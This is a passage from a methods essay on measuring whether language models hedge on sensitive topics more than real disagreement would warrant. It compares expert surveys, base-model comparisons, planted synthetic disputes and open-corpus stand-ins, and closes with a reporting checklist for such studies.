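A *survey of experts* measures how much informed people disagree. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago, for example, regularly asks panels of economists whether they agree with short policy statements. A survey avoids the search and classification errors of a corpus count, but its result depends on whom the organisers consider an expert. A panel of climate scientists might divide differently over a carbon tax than a panel of energy economists. Surveys also cover few subjects, and the experts' views may not appear in a model's training text.

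Systematic reviews are the natural baseline if a model should hedge according to the quality of the evidence. But they can go out of date, and a regression limited to claims with a review would leave out many of the political topics on which people suspect models of hedging to avoid offence.

Lists of controversial issues take little effort to use, but they usually treat every issue alike. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes an audit for contested subjects on which a model answers without hedge words. It tests whether more than 33 per cent of answers lack a hedge, on the assumption that a well-calibrated model would hedge at least 67 per cent of the time. A model that left 40 per cent of its answers unhedged could fail this test but would pass if the threshold were 50 per cent. The right rate surely differs between a claim that splits the text evenly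 and one that splits it nineteen to one. Such a list may also include issues because they are sensitive, and then it can't be used to distinguish sensitivity from disagreement.

The *same model before post-training* gives a more direct comparison, since both versions learned from the same pretraining text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six models on exam questions in three setups: the base model, the instruction-tuned model given plain text, and the instruction-tuned model in its chat format. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points for the base models, 19 for the tuned models with plain text and 22 for the tuned models in the chat format. A researcher who compared only the first and last setups would have attributed the effect of the chat format to training.

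A study of hedging could use the same three versions and compare how much hedging post-training adds on different topics. If a base model hedged in 20 per cent of answers on sensitive topics and 10 per cent on others, and the tuned model hedged in 60 and 20 per cent, post-training would have added 40 points on sensitive topics and 10 on others. The researcher could calculate that 30-point difference without a corpus count. But post-training might also teach a model to mention disagreement wherever it exists, which would add more hedging on disputed topics whether or not they were sensitive. The researcher would still need an estimate of disagreement to rule this out. Base models also answer inconsistently, which is another difficulty.

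*Training small models on planted disagreement* removes most of the uncertainty about the text. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, because it is hard to estimate how common a real fact is even with full access to the training data. Krestnikov and Pham and colleagues planted conflicting answers in a similar way, but they measured which answer a model preferred, not how it hedged. Researchers can also plant hedges. SYNTH, the synthetic training set in *It's All Training* (2026), includes explicit expressions of confidence and doubt in its examples of reasoning, to test whether models would learn to use them appropriately.

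Planted disagreement would also be a good way to check the regression test. A researcher could plant 200 invented disputes with known splits, then fine-tune the model to be cautious on 100 that tend to be the more divided ones. Running the whole procedure, from search to regression, would show whether it recovers the effect of the fine-tuning. Repeating this without the fine-tuning would show how large a false effect the procedure produces. However, small models and invented disputes may behave differently from large models and real politics. If the researcher starts from an existing model, the invented names might also have appeared in its original training text. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that it cannot rule this out for its synthetic claims.

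### Models with undisclosed training data

For a commercial model with an undisclosed corpus, the researcher has to use an open corpus instead, and any difference between the two adds measurement error. If true disagreement in the two corpora has a correlation of t, the effective reliability is q × t². With q = 0.8 and t = 0.9, it falls to 0.65, and the false effect in the example with b = 1 and r = 0.6 rises from 0.17 to 0.28.

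The similarity between open corpora suggests that t could be high, but the published correlations are for net stance, not for how divided the text is. The formula also assumes that the differences are unrelated to sensitivity. Commercial developers may well filter sensitive subjects more heavily or license news coverage of them, which could bias the result in either direction. Using two open corpora as the two independent estimates wouldn't remove this error, since both may lack the same licensed journalism.

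A researcher usually can't test the base version of a commercial model either, so the result is best described as hedging relative to open web text. A researcher can check this stand-in for the pretraining corpus on an open model. If the same claims and prompts give a similar β₂ whether the baseline comes from the open model's own corpus or from the stand-in, the stand-in is probably adequate for that model, though this doesn't prove it is adequate for the commercial one.

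### A reporting checklist

A study that uses a corpus count to judge hedging should report:

- **Claims:** the exact wording used for both the corpus and the model, how the researchers chose the claims, and any they dropped.
- **Corpus:** its name and version, and whether the model was trained on it or it is a stand-in.
- **Counts:** supporting, opposing, mixed and neutral documents for each claim and source type, with copies both counted and grouped.
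- **Search and labelling errors:** recall, sensitivity and specificity for each side, separately for sensitive and other topics.
- **Reliability:** the value of q across the chosen topics, how the researchers estimated it, and which errors their two estimates might share.
- **Topic sensitivity:** who rated it, what they could see when they did so, and how strongly it correlates with estimated disagreement.
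- **Hedging:** at least one measure of wording or commitment and one of the spread of answers, with the prompts, the temperature, the number of samples and the agreement with human graders.
- **Regression:** the number of topics, the other variables included, and the effect of sensitivity with its interval, before and after correction for error.
- **Break-even value:** the reliability at which the effect of sensitivity would disappear.
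- **Second baseline:** the result from the base model, an expert survey or another source, including any disagreement with the corpus count.
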